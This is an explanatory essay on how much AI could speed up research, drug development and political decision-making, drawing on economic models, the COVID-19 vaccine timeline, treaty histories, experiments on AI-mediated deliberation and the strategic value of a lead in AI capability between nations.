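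Companies can also test candidates in parallel. With 20 at once, the chance that at least one succeeds within eight years is 92%, provided their failures are unrelated. Failures are often related, because drugs based on the same mistaken theory of a disease tend to fail together.

AI could therefore increase the number of new drugs much more than it shortens the time each one takes. With perfect candidates, the same number of drugs entering trials would produce 8.6 times as many approvals. But companies would have to run more than five times as many Phase III trials, because far fewer drugs would drop out before that stage, which is the largest and most expensive.

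Changing the trials themselves would shorten the wait for each drug. Running Phases I and II together would save a year and a half, and replacing Phase II with a reliable laboratory or computer model would save two and a half. If the first three stages and the review also took no time, development would take six years with the combined phases, which is 2.3 times faster, or five years with the model, which is 2.7 times faster. But regulators would want evidence that the model predicts what happens in patients, and collecting that evidence would require trials.

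Drugs that work better need smaller trials. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. But the trial must still be large enough to detect rare side effects. Even if none of 30,000 patients has a particular reaction, researchers can rule out only that it affects more than about one person in 10,000.

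### What urgency achieved without AI

The COVID-19 vaccines show how much people can shorten this process when they have to. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days later. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, Phase III began on 27 July, the first results came on 16 November, and US regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. The whole process took 342 days, and designing the vaccine instantly would have shortened it by only two.

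In Paul and colleagues' figures, the stages from animal tests to launch take nine years, so Moderna completed them roughly ten times faster. Vaccines and drugs aren't directly comparable, and the authorisation was for emergency use only, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain fully. Much of the usual delay must come from money, caution and the order in which companies do things.

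Some of the conditions would be hard to repeat. The vaccine's design drew on decades of earlier research. Companies overlapped stages that they normally run one after another, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. The trial enrolled 30,000 people during a severe epidemic, so enough of them caught the disease within months to show that the vaccine prevented about 94% of cases. A drug trial for a disease that progresses slowly would take much longer. If hundreds of drugs were developed with the same urgency, their trials would also compete for volunteers and clinics.

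Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks even this was too slow and that the vaccines arguably should have been approved in about two months. But Moderna's two doses were four weeks apart, and US regulators wanted about two months of safety data after the second. Those steps alone add up to about three months, so going faster would have meant accepting less evidence about safety.

### How slow tasks hold back fast ones

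In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones generalises the drug example to any field. In his model, a research project consists of many tasks, some done by people and some by machines. The speed of progress is an average of the output of all the tasks, with the weakest counting most. A parameter θ (theta) sets how much. At θ = 1 it is an ordinary average, and a huge gain in one task can make up for poor results elsewhere. At θ = −1 (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5) it is the harmonic mean, which stays low if any sizeable part stays low.

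Jones then assumes that a laboratory has a fixed budget and spends it as well as it can. If AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks and θ is −1, progress speeds up by a factor of

1 / u²

where u is the share of the original budget that paid for the remaining tasks. By Amdahl's law the factor would be only 1/u. The extra 1/u comes from the money saved, which the laboratory can spend on the tasks that are still slow.

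About two thirds of research spending goes on labour, and the rest goes on equipment, materials and buildings. If everything in that last third became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times faster. But better AI doesn't improve a microscope or a particle accelerator. If AI could do only half of what the last third pays for, progress would be 1.44 times faster.

Much larger gains require AI to take over people's tasks. With infinitely productive machines, progress becomes four times faster if AI takes over a quarter of human tasks, and 225 times faster if it takes over 90%. Jones calls AI transformative if it speeds up progress tenfold, roughly the lower end of what the industrial revolution did for economic growth. A tenfold speedup requires AI to take over about half of human research tasks, however brilliant it is at the others. If half of the non-labour spending goes on things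 that stay as slow as before, the required share rises to about 78% under the same formula.

The results depend heavily on θ. Jones cites an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor that estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found it to be below zero in all of them and about −1 in the typical one. But that study measured how the contributions of different people combine, and those of machines and people may combine differently. As further evidence, Jones notes that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate.

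Even this model may underestimate how long drug development would take. It measures progress per dollar and assumes that money saved on thinking can speed up the remaining tasks. A company can use that money to run more trials, but it still has to wait five years to collect patients' five-year survival data.

Economists call the slow tasks weak links. In many projects, failure at one critical task ruins the whole project, as when an otherwise perfect drug turns out to damage the liver. Jones points out that the same problem arises again when the results of different fields combine. Someone cured of cancer can still die of heart disease, so greatly extending life requires progress against many diseases at once. If half of all fields advanced ten times faster and the other half didn't speed up, the harmonic mean of their speeds would rise only 1.8-fold.

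Smaller speedups would still matter a great deal. Jones considers a case in which AI raises productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, less than one and a half times the old rate. After 150 years, living standards would be 47 times today's level instead of 15 times.

### Amodei's case for ten times faster biology

Amodei expects much more than this in biology. The October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* predicts that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. Amodei defines powerful AI as millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. This AI would run the whole research process, including telling people or robots which experiments to do.

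Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells grow no faster for a clever biologist, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead.
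- Laws, ethics and people's habits rule out some shortcuts.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of these over time, for example by developing cell experiments that replace animal ones.

The tenfold figure comes from a guess about discoveries. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. A small number of people make these discoveries, often more than one each, so skill seems to matter more than luck or long experiments. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most such discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

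This evidence has other explanations. Successful scientists attract more money and better colleagues, which would also lead to repeated success. CRISPR's potential is obvious only in hindsight. Biologists in the 1980s knew of many other curiosities that led nowhere, and testing them all would have taken a lot of laboratory work. Amodei's company sells AI, though he calls his list of predictions not rigorous and almost certainly wrong in its details.

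Delays are why Amodei doesn't predict a hundredfold speedup. A century of progress in one year would require almost everything to work the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new microscopes. But he is open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, which would be at least a hundredfold speedup on average. A decade, unlike a single year, leaves time for several rounds of experiments, with an enormous number running in parallel in each. A limit on how quickly one project can finish doesn't by itself limit how many can finish in a decade.

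The forecast therefore depends on a large expansion of laboratories and trials. Amodei thinks drugs could take about a year from start to finish if they work well and run through trials in parallel. COVID-19 vaccines came close to this, but that speed would have to become routine.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower process. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products, getting people to use them, and making the slower organisational changes needed to benefit from them. Faster invention doesn't automatically speed up the later steps.

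Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station, electric motors did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around the flow of work, and retrained and reorganised their workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its own tests but missed two thirds of cases when researchers checked it in hospitals. Part of the problem was that it used antibiotic prescriptions as a clue, but a doctor who prescribes antibiotics has already spotted the infection. Errors like this appear only in real use, so each round of improvement has to wait until the tool has been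 used long enough to reveal them.

*Could AI Slow Science?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to research. It notes that scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, without a comparable speedup in progress. If the bottleneck is absorbing and testing ideas, AI that produces more papers could make it worse.

Recent evidence on adoption is mixed. Among the quantitative social scientists surveyed for Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), regular use of coding agents rose from 20% to 40% in seven months. Factories adopted electricity far more slowly, but rebuilding a factory is harder than learning to use a program. Amodei notes that medicine, unlike nuclear power or supersonic flight, usually reaches people once it is approved. For drugs, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore applies mainly to the trials and the rules around them. COVID-19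 showed that institutions can move ten times faster for one product in an emergency, but not that they would do so for everything at once.

### Proofs and proteins

Mathematics does not need trials. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language, so AI can try many approaches and discard the ones that fail without waiting for a person. AI settled several famous open problems in 2026, including one that carried a $1 million prize.

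Theoretical physics can move almost as fast. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, the science writer and former physicist Matt von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies to do a calculation in a simplified theory of particles. Physicists knew how to do it in principle, but it seemed out of reach in practice. Claude did it within a month. Cases like these show that AI can do individual tasks extremely quickly. They are weaker evidence about how fast whole fields can move, because mathematicians and physicists still need to understand a result before they can build on it.

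The gains are smaller in laboratory science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do the same work about 1.2 times faster. They put most of the saved time back into research.

Much of that research then waits for testing. About 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to later stages, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu told Peter Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. Hall notes that the survey recruited scientists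 through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

Automated laboratories could relieve the bottleneck, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University, told Hall that they are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments. Animal experiments are much harder to automate, and existing automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive.

Social science falls in between, because much of the work happens on a computer. Anthropic gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists free access to its coding agent and followed them for six months. They started 14% more projects than a control group but didn't submit or post more papers. A paper usually takes much longer than six months, so some of the extra projects may produce papers later. The comparison also understates the effect of using AI, because many in the control group used it anyway. For data analysis,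 35% of the control group used AI, compared with 42% of those given free access.

AI may also change which questions scientists ask. A study reported by the American radio station WKMS (2026) found that science is narrowing around what AI tools can do. The study looked at existing work, so it can't establish that AI is the cause. But if scientists move towards questions with plenty of data, progress could speed up in those areas while other areas lose researchers.

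### Which fields have the most room to speed up

Jones is also a lead author of Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), which estimates the possible gains by field. If AI did everything in research except the physical work, scientific output for the same budget would rise 15- to 16-fold in fields such as computing, mathematics and statistics, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026). In biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work, it would rise only three- to fourfold. With current AI, the estimated gain is about twofold for computing and statistics and 1.4-fold for chemistry, assuming nearly everyone uses it. These figures are calculated, not measured, and leave out some of the cost of equipment and materials.

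The limits are tighter where a field needs a huge new machine. Physicists began planning the Large Hadron Collider, the world's most powerful particle accelerator, in 1984. Its backers approved it in 1994, and it produced its first collisions in 2009. Even if AI had eliminated the ten years before approval, the project would still have taken 15 years, only 1.7 times faster than it did. Factories are also slow to build, though some of the delay is avoidable. Chinese builders finish a new one at least twice as fast as builders in most Western countries, so those countries could build twice as fast without new technology.

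The table ranks fields by how far their slowest step would let them speed up if AI did nearly all the thinking.

| Field | Slowest step | Rough speedup it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | People understanding and using the results | 15 or more |
| Computing and statistics | Computing power and data | Up to about 15, less where experiments need scarce chips |
| Chemistry, materials science and laboratory biology | Physical experiments | 3 to 4, more with automated laboratories |
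| Manufacturing | Building and starting up factories | About 2 from faster construction |
| Drug development | Trials in people | 1.8 per drug, about 10 under emergency conditions |
| Particle physics | Building the next accelerator | Less than 2 |

The figures in the first three rows measure output for a given budget, and the others measure how long one project takes. Drug development would rank higher by output, because better candidates could increase approvals several-fold without shortening any trial. It is also the field where the limit depends most on choices about risk and money. Particle physicists can't remove their limit by changing rules, because they have to wait for accelerators to be built, unless AI finds a much quicker way to build one or a way to test their theories without one.

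## Which political decisions AI could speed up

Drug trials are slow partly because of rules, and although legislators can change rules, that takes time too. For example, in the early 2000s, Americans became concerned that the system for allocating donated kidneys treated some patients unfairly. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how reformers took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation to produce a new formula. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the formula, which weighs ten factors.

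How much of that time AI could have saved depends on which steps were slow. Most political decisions go through roughly the same ones.

| Step | What AI can shorten | What sets the remaining time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | Searching reports and complaints for patterns | How long the harm takes to appear, and whether officials pay attention |
| Gathering evidence | Reading, modelling and summarising | Surveys, trials and inspections |
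| Drafting options | Writing the text and comparing it with existing law | Lawyers' checks |
| Consulting | Sorting and summarising replies | Notice periods, and the time people need to read and reply |
| Bargaining | Finding possible trades and wording compromises | What each side will concede, and how far it trusts the other |
| Authorising | Briefing legislators and answering their questions | Elections, parliamentary sessions and ratification |
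| Carrying out | Writing guidance and handling routine cases | Hiring, construction and court challenges |
| Reviewing | Monitoring results | How long the effects take to appear |

AI helps most with reading and writing, but the law sets how long some other steps take. A US agency usually gives the public 30 to 60 days to comment on a proposed regulation, and a major rule generally can't take effect until 60 days after publication. Those two waits add up to three to four months, even if the agency does everything else instantly.

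Elections delay decisions, because a party that expects to win the next one has a reason to wait until then. Trust also takes time, because governments learn through repeated dealings whether others keep their promises. AI can't lengthen that track record, although it can summarise it.

### A treaty in 675 days

New START, a treaty signed in 2010, limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev ordered the talks on 1 April 2009, and the treaty came into force on 5 February 2011. The last column of the table gives estimates of how long each stage would have taken if analysis and drafting had taken no time. These are based on a guess that this work filled half of the negotiations and half of the Senate committee's time.

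| Stage | Dates | Days | Days without analysis and drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating the text | 1 April 2009 to 8 April 2010 | 372 | 186 |
| Preparing the documents for the US Senate | 8 April to 13 May 2010 | 35 | 0 |
| Senate committee hearings and vote | 13 May to 16 September 2010 | 126 | 63 |
| Reaching a vote of the full Senate | 16 September to 22 December 2010 | 97 | 97 |
| Russian ratification and exchange of documents | 22 December 2010 to 5 February 2011 | 45 | 45 |
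| Total | | 675 | 391 |

On these assumptions, the process would have been 1.7 times faster. Even if the first three stages had consisted entirely of analysis and drafting, the last two would still have taken 142 days, and the process would have been only 4.8 times faster.

The full Senate debated the treaty for only about a week. Before that, the government spent months bargaining with Republican senators over money to modernise the US nuclear arsenal, and congressional elections took place in November. Senators also sent the government more than 900 written questions. AI could have drafted the answers in minutes, but a senator who spent three minutes reading each one would have needed 45 hours.

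Carrying out the treaty took much longer than agreeing on it. Each country had seven years, until February 2018, to bring its weapons below the limits.

Leaders who badly want a treaty can move faster without AI. President John F. Kennedy announced talks on a nuclear test ban on 10 June 1963, less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Negotiators agreed the text by 25 July, the Senate approved it on 24 September, and the treaty came into force on 10 October. The whole process took 122 days, 5.5 times faster than New START. As with the COVID-19 vaccines, earlier work made this speed possible, because the two sides had negotiated on and off since 1958. They also left out underground tests, the hardest part to agree on.

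### Why governments might want to go faster

If technology advanced ten times faster but treaties took as long as before, technology would change as much in the 675 days that New START took as it now does in 18 years. The weapons covered by a treaty could be obsolete by the time negotiators finished it.

Anders Sandberg's *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), a paper on the consequences of faster computing, compares slow control to steering a boat. Someone who reacts too late oversteers, and the boat swings from side to side. Faster reactions make the boat stable, but control can become unstable again if the thing being controlled speeds up and the controller doesn't. On this view, a government that makes decisions faster may only keep the control it already had.

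### Reading and drafting inside government

The clearest savings so far come from public consultations. The British government built an AI tool, Consult, that sorts the public's replies into themes. It took about two hours and cost £240 to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry, according to Think Digital Partners' *Government built AI Consult saves thousands of staff days* (2025). Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results, whereas sorting by hand would have taken weeks.

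The responsible department told PublicTechnology that sorting replies with AI helped to speed up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales. But ministers still needed Parliament to pass a law before they could abolish it. AI also speeds up a whole consultation less than it speeds up the sorting. If people have eight weeks to reply and AI cuts the sorting from four weeks to three days, the consultation becomes 1.4 times faster.

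Consult agreed with human analysts 83% of the time, while two human teams agreed with each other 55% of the time. The 83% could be too high if the analysts saw Consult's answers first, because people often accept a suggestion they wouldn't have made themselves. In a Scottish test described in *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, reviewers started from the tool's answers, left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses and took a median of 23 seconds per response. At that pace, the water review's 50,000 responses would take about 320 hours. If the 22 hours spent on that review were the experts' combined time, they had 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have read them all.

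Local planners also spend weeks reading and sorting replies, and MHCLG Digital's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) describes a trial by the British housing ministry to speed up their work. According to the official web page *Consult* (2026), more teams wanted to use Consult by July 2026 than it could serve, and the government planned to offer it to every department in 2027.

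The evidence on drafting laws is less encouraging. Staff in the US Congress use Claude and ChatGPT to write bills, but congressional lawyers say that fixing these drafts takes longer than writing a bill themselves (Stan 2026, *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*). If so, AI saves the staff time but makes more work for the lawyers. Similarly, scientists who generate ideas faster have ended up with longer queues for experiments.

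US agencies also use AI to write regulations. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn these regulations, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports concern that agencies will find their decisions harder to explain and defend. An agency that loses in court may have to start again, so saving a few weeks on drafting could delay a regulation by years.

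Maggy Krell, a member of the California Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 to stop AI from replacing human decisions in lawmaking, according to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026).

### Helping people to agree

Bargaining and consultation would speed up more if AI could help people reach agreement. The best-known test is *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), a series of experiments on a system called the Habermas Machine, with more than 5,700 participants in Britain.

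People worked in small groups, usually of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote a short opinion in private. One AI model then drafted many statements for the group, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the leading statements. Members ranked them and criticised the winner in writing, the AI wrote new versions, and the members voted again.

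To compare the AI with people, Tessler and colleagues chose one participant in each of 75 groups to mediate. These mediators received some training and a bonus for writing statements that the group preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The human mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that AI would do better than an experienced diplomat.

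The discussions also brought people's views closer together. In one set of groups, the share whose members were all on the same side of an issue rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't increase when people only read one another's opinions. But views converged by a similar amount when a human mediator's statement beat the AI's, so the method of mediation may matter more than whether a human or an AI mediates.

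The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. Participants discussed nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions. On five of the questions, there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. Opinion on Brexit didn't move at all. The assembly also left out the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally hear, and its outcome had no consequences for the participants.

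The time saved was modest. The AI wrote a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. But discussing one question with the AI still took about 15 minutes, because people had to write, read and vote. If a human mediator had needed five minutes for each of the two drafts, the discussion would have taken 25 minutes, so the AI would have made it 1.7 times faster.

Larger groups could gain much more. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. If each stage took 15 minutes, the whole process would take 45 minutes. They say this needs testing, partly because a statement that satisfies 1,000 people might contain very little substance.

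Later experiments had mixed results. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked. In some groups, an AI summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and questioned early agreement. This raised the share of groups that chose correctly from 33% to 57%. The groups with AI exchanged about as many messages as those without it and replied about as quickly, so there was no sign that they decided faster.

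In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), AI didn't significantly increase agreement among 879 people who divided real money between charities, though it changed some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Dividing money this way is closer to politics than choosing a job candidate is, because it has no correct answer that members can find by sharing what they know. However, each discussion lasted at most five minutes, which is little time to change anyone's mind.

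### Negotiation and verification

AI may be more useful to negotiators who have secrets. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) had pairs of people negotiate the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, an AI then interviewed the buyer and seller separately and proposed a new deal, which replaced the first only if both accepted. Participants adopted the new deal 87% of the time.

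The timing matters because negotiators who reveal secrets before agreeing on a price risk getting a worse one. A buyer who urgently needs the domain won't admit it, since the seller could then ask for more. Once the first deal is fixed, the buyer can safely mention the deadline, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too. The AI rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms that the participants hadn't thought to include.

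This makes deals better rather than faster, since the interviews add a step. A treaty is also harder than a private sale, because governments will keep some of their secrets for the next negotiation and diplomats can't accept a new deal on behalf of their legislatures.

AI could also help governments reach arms control agreements by making compliance easier to verify. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Inspections mattered because instruments couldn't always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. An AI that could reliably tell them apart would have narrowed the disagreement, provided both governments trusted it. But New START's inspectors had to visit missile bases to check how many warheads a missile carried, and faster analysis doesn't replace such visits.

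### Delays that protect people

A slow decision gives people time to change their minds. President Kennedy took six days to announce a response after learning of Soviet missiles in Cuba, and in that time several of his advisers switched from supporting an air strike to supporting a naval blockade. Robert Kennedy, who took part, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* quotes this and calculates that, at ten times the speed, the whole crisis would have lasted 31 hours. The paper compares faster technological progress to technology advancing at its usual pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

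Antony Blinken, a former US deputy secretary of state who later became secretary of state, called speed the biggest change he had seen in almost 25 years in government. In RAND's *Can Humans Survive a Faster Future?* (2018), he expected it to make bad decisions more likely, and recalled several attacks that people immediately labelled terrorism but that turned out to be something else. The RAND study behind the article, *Speed and Security* (Bouskill, Chonde and Welser, 2018), draws on published research and three group discussions, so it offers informed opinion about the danger but doesn't measure how much worse hurried decisions are.

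A political system can also benefit when its parts change at different speeds. Sandberg notes that constitutions change slowly, laws somewhat faster, and policies faster still, which lets the slower layers control the faster ones. If a government could change its constitution as quickly as its policies, a temporary majority could remove the rules that restrain it.

Some delays protect people, such as a notice period that gives them a chance to object. AI can leave those in place and shorten the delays that protect nobody, such as the time replies sit unread.

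Keeping a person in charge doesn't help if that person has no time to think. An official who has to approve 1,000 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. Sandberg describes the same problem for drone pilots, who become the slowest part of the system as the machines get faster, and get the blame both for slowing it down and for any morally questionable decision. Sandberg also warns that governments may come to prefer routine procedures that computers can handle over slower ones that need judgement.

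Speeding up a decision can also make it less legitimate. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the political theorist Volpe's argument that designing a system to produce consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, which is for people to reason freely with one another. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships that democratic participation depends on. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never spoke to one another directly. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this removes the chance to build relationships, which could matter if participants later have to carry out what they agreed.

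People's approval isn't a reliable test of whether a process is fair. In the charity experiment, participants preferred having the AI, and most said this was because it was more inclusive, but participation was no more equal with it. They also reported more trust in the process under the same conditions where the AI changed where the money went.

The fastest option would be for AI to take part on people's behalf. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website where each user's AI agent learns the user's views and then joins debates while the user is away. The agents' opinions were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. This suggests that agents partly expressed the AI's usual answer instead of their users' views, though only 33 opinions came from interviews, and the people interviewed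 may differ from other users. A vote among such agents could be very fast but reflect little of what the public thinks.

### Decisions that already outrun people

Sandberg distinguishes two gaps that faster computing creates: a cybernetic gap, where a system changes faster than its controllers can follow, and an ethical gap, where computers act faster than people can decide what the goals should be. Both gaps already exist in financial markets and air defence.

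Delays in automated trading fell from about a second around 2000 to a few thousandths of a second by 2010. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. The recovery began after an automatic safeguard stopped trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. The pause interrupted the selling, although nobody could have worked out the cause in that time. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

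Regulators also set new limits, known as circuit breakers, that leave time for human judgement. A 7% fall in the S&P 500, a broad index of US shares, now normally stops trading for 15 minutes, as happened four times in March 2020. But a badly chosen limit can do harm. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets after a 7% fall. The rule closed them twice in four days, apparently in part because traders rushed to sell before the limit was reached, and regulators then suspended it. Sandberg adds that circuit breakers respond only to events that their designers described in advance, so they can create a false sense of security.

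Air defence is harder because nobody can undo a missile strike. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The operators had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US military, later called for operators to have more involvement and control.

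More human control doesn't always prevent such mistakes. The Center for Public Integrity's *Scary fast* reports the argument that fast computers might make fewer errors than people. In 1988, for example, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but some of the crew, under great stress, reported that it was descending towards them.

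Since 2012, US policy has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It makes some allowance for defences against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. In those cases, people use their judgement beforehand, when deciding where to switch on the automatic mode and what it may shoot at.

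The time available for a political decision can be nearly as short. Sandberg estimates that a nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just enough for a phone call between leaders, but only five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi. When there is no time to deliberate, people can still carry out plans they have already made. A legislature could likewise pass a law that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. It would then have finished consulting, bargaining and voting before the emergency began, though only for emergencies that someone had foreseen.

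## How acceleration shortens strategic time

In a missile attack, leaders already have only minutes to decide. Faster technology would also shorten the months and years that governments usually have to notice what a rival is doing, argue about it and respond. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining that all the events of 1925 to 2025 took place in the ten years after 1925.

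| Event | Actual date | Compressed date |
|---|---|---|
| First nonstop flight across the Pacific | October 1931 | Late 1925 |
| Discovery of nuclear fission | December 1938 | Mid-1926 |
| Start of the Manhattan Project to build an atomic bomb | August 1942 | October 1926 |
| First atomic bomb test | July 1945 | Early 1927 |
| Cuban missile crisis | October 1962 | Late 1928 |
| First people on the Moon | July 1969 | Mid-1929 |

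On this calendar, the Second World War lasts about seven months. The United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all appear within eight months. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to talk a submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

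The danger comes from asymmetric acceleration, which speeds up some activities, such as inventing weapons, more than others, such as agreeing on rules for them. Suppose technology alone had advanced ten times faster from 1939 and the Second World War had still lasted six years. The war would have begun with the weapons of 1939 and ended with the designs of 1999, so pilots who had trained on propeller aircraft could have met stealth bombers. If people's thoughts, armies and parliaments had all sped up tenfold too, history would have taken the same course in a tenth of the time.

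That example overstates the effect, because manufacturing and testing would have delayed many of those designs. But these delays slow some weapons and some rivals more than others.

### What a six-month lead is worth

Suppose one country reaches every level of AI capability six months before another. If progress became ten times faster, the same six-month lead would amount to five years of progress at today's pace, which is more than the progress between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

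This assumes that the follower stays six months behind on the calendar, which depends on when the follower speeds up and by how much. In the table, the leader starts six months ahead and immediately begins to progress at ten times today's pace. The gap is in years of progress at today's pace.

| What the follower does | Gap after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up tenfold on the same day | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
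| Speeds up tenfold on reaching the level at which the leader did | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Speeds up fivefold on the same day | 3 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Never speeds up | 5 | 9.5 | 18.5 |

The first row could describe a world in which the leader sells its best AI to everyone, so the follower needs only 18 days to reach the leader's current position. The second row fits better if each country has to build its own AI researchers.

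If progress keeps accelerating, the gap between two countries grows even when both follow the same path. At the growth rates Chan and colleagues use for fully automated AI research, a leader that starts six months early has software about three times as good as the follower's when the follower starts. Nine months later, when the leader's progress has become ten times faster, its software is about 50 times as good as the follower's, even though the follower is still only six months behind. Ord warns that this widening gap makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

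Copying limits how far a leader can get ahead. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, which anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. If progress became ten times faster and the delay stayed at four months, open models would be behind by more than three years of progress at today's pace. To keep the gap in capability as small as it is now, imitators would have to catch up in 12 days, but a large training run can take three months. The estimate compares only released models, so the gap to companies' best internal models is probably larger.

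A country can catch up faster by stealing a finished model than by imitating it. Theft closes the gap in a day, but the country still needs chips to run the model. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it can run a tenth as many AI researchers and a tenth as many experiments, so by the Cobb-Douglas formula used earlier, its software improves a tenth as fast. If the leader is moving at ten times today's pace, the country falls behind by nine months of progress at today's pace within a month, and has to steal again to catch up.

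A country could be six months ahead in developing AI models and still be behind in other areas that matter to its government. RAND (2026) divides national competition over AI into five related races, including those to develop AGI, to gain military power from AI and to adopt AI throughout the economy.

### Whether a modest lead could become decisive

Chan and colleagues argue that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Cyber weapons need no factories, so a better AI could produce and use them almost at once.

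Most other weapons take time to make. The Manhattan Project spent more than 80% of its money on the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. It took more than two years from the start of construction at Oak Ridge's main enrichment plant to deliver enough uranium for one bomb, and having a perfect design on the first day would not have removed that wait.

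But such delays don't cancel a lead. If both countries need two years to build each weapon, the follower still gets it six months after the leader. How much that matters depends on whether the leader could do something irreversible in those six months.

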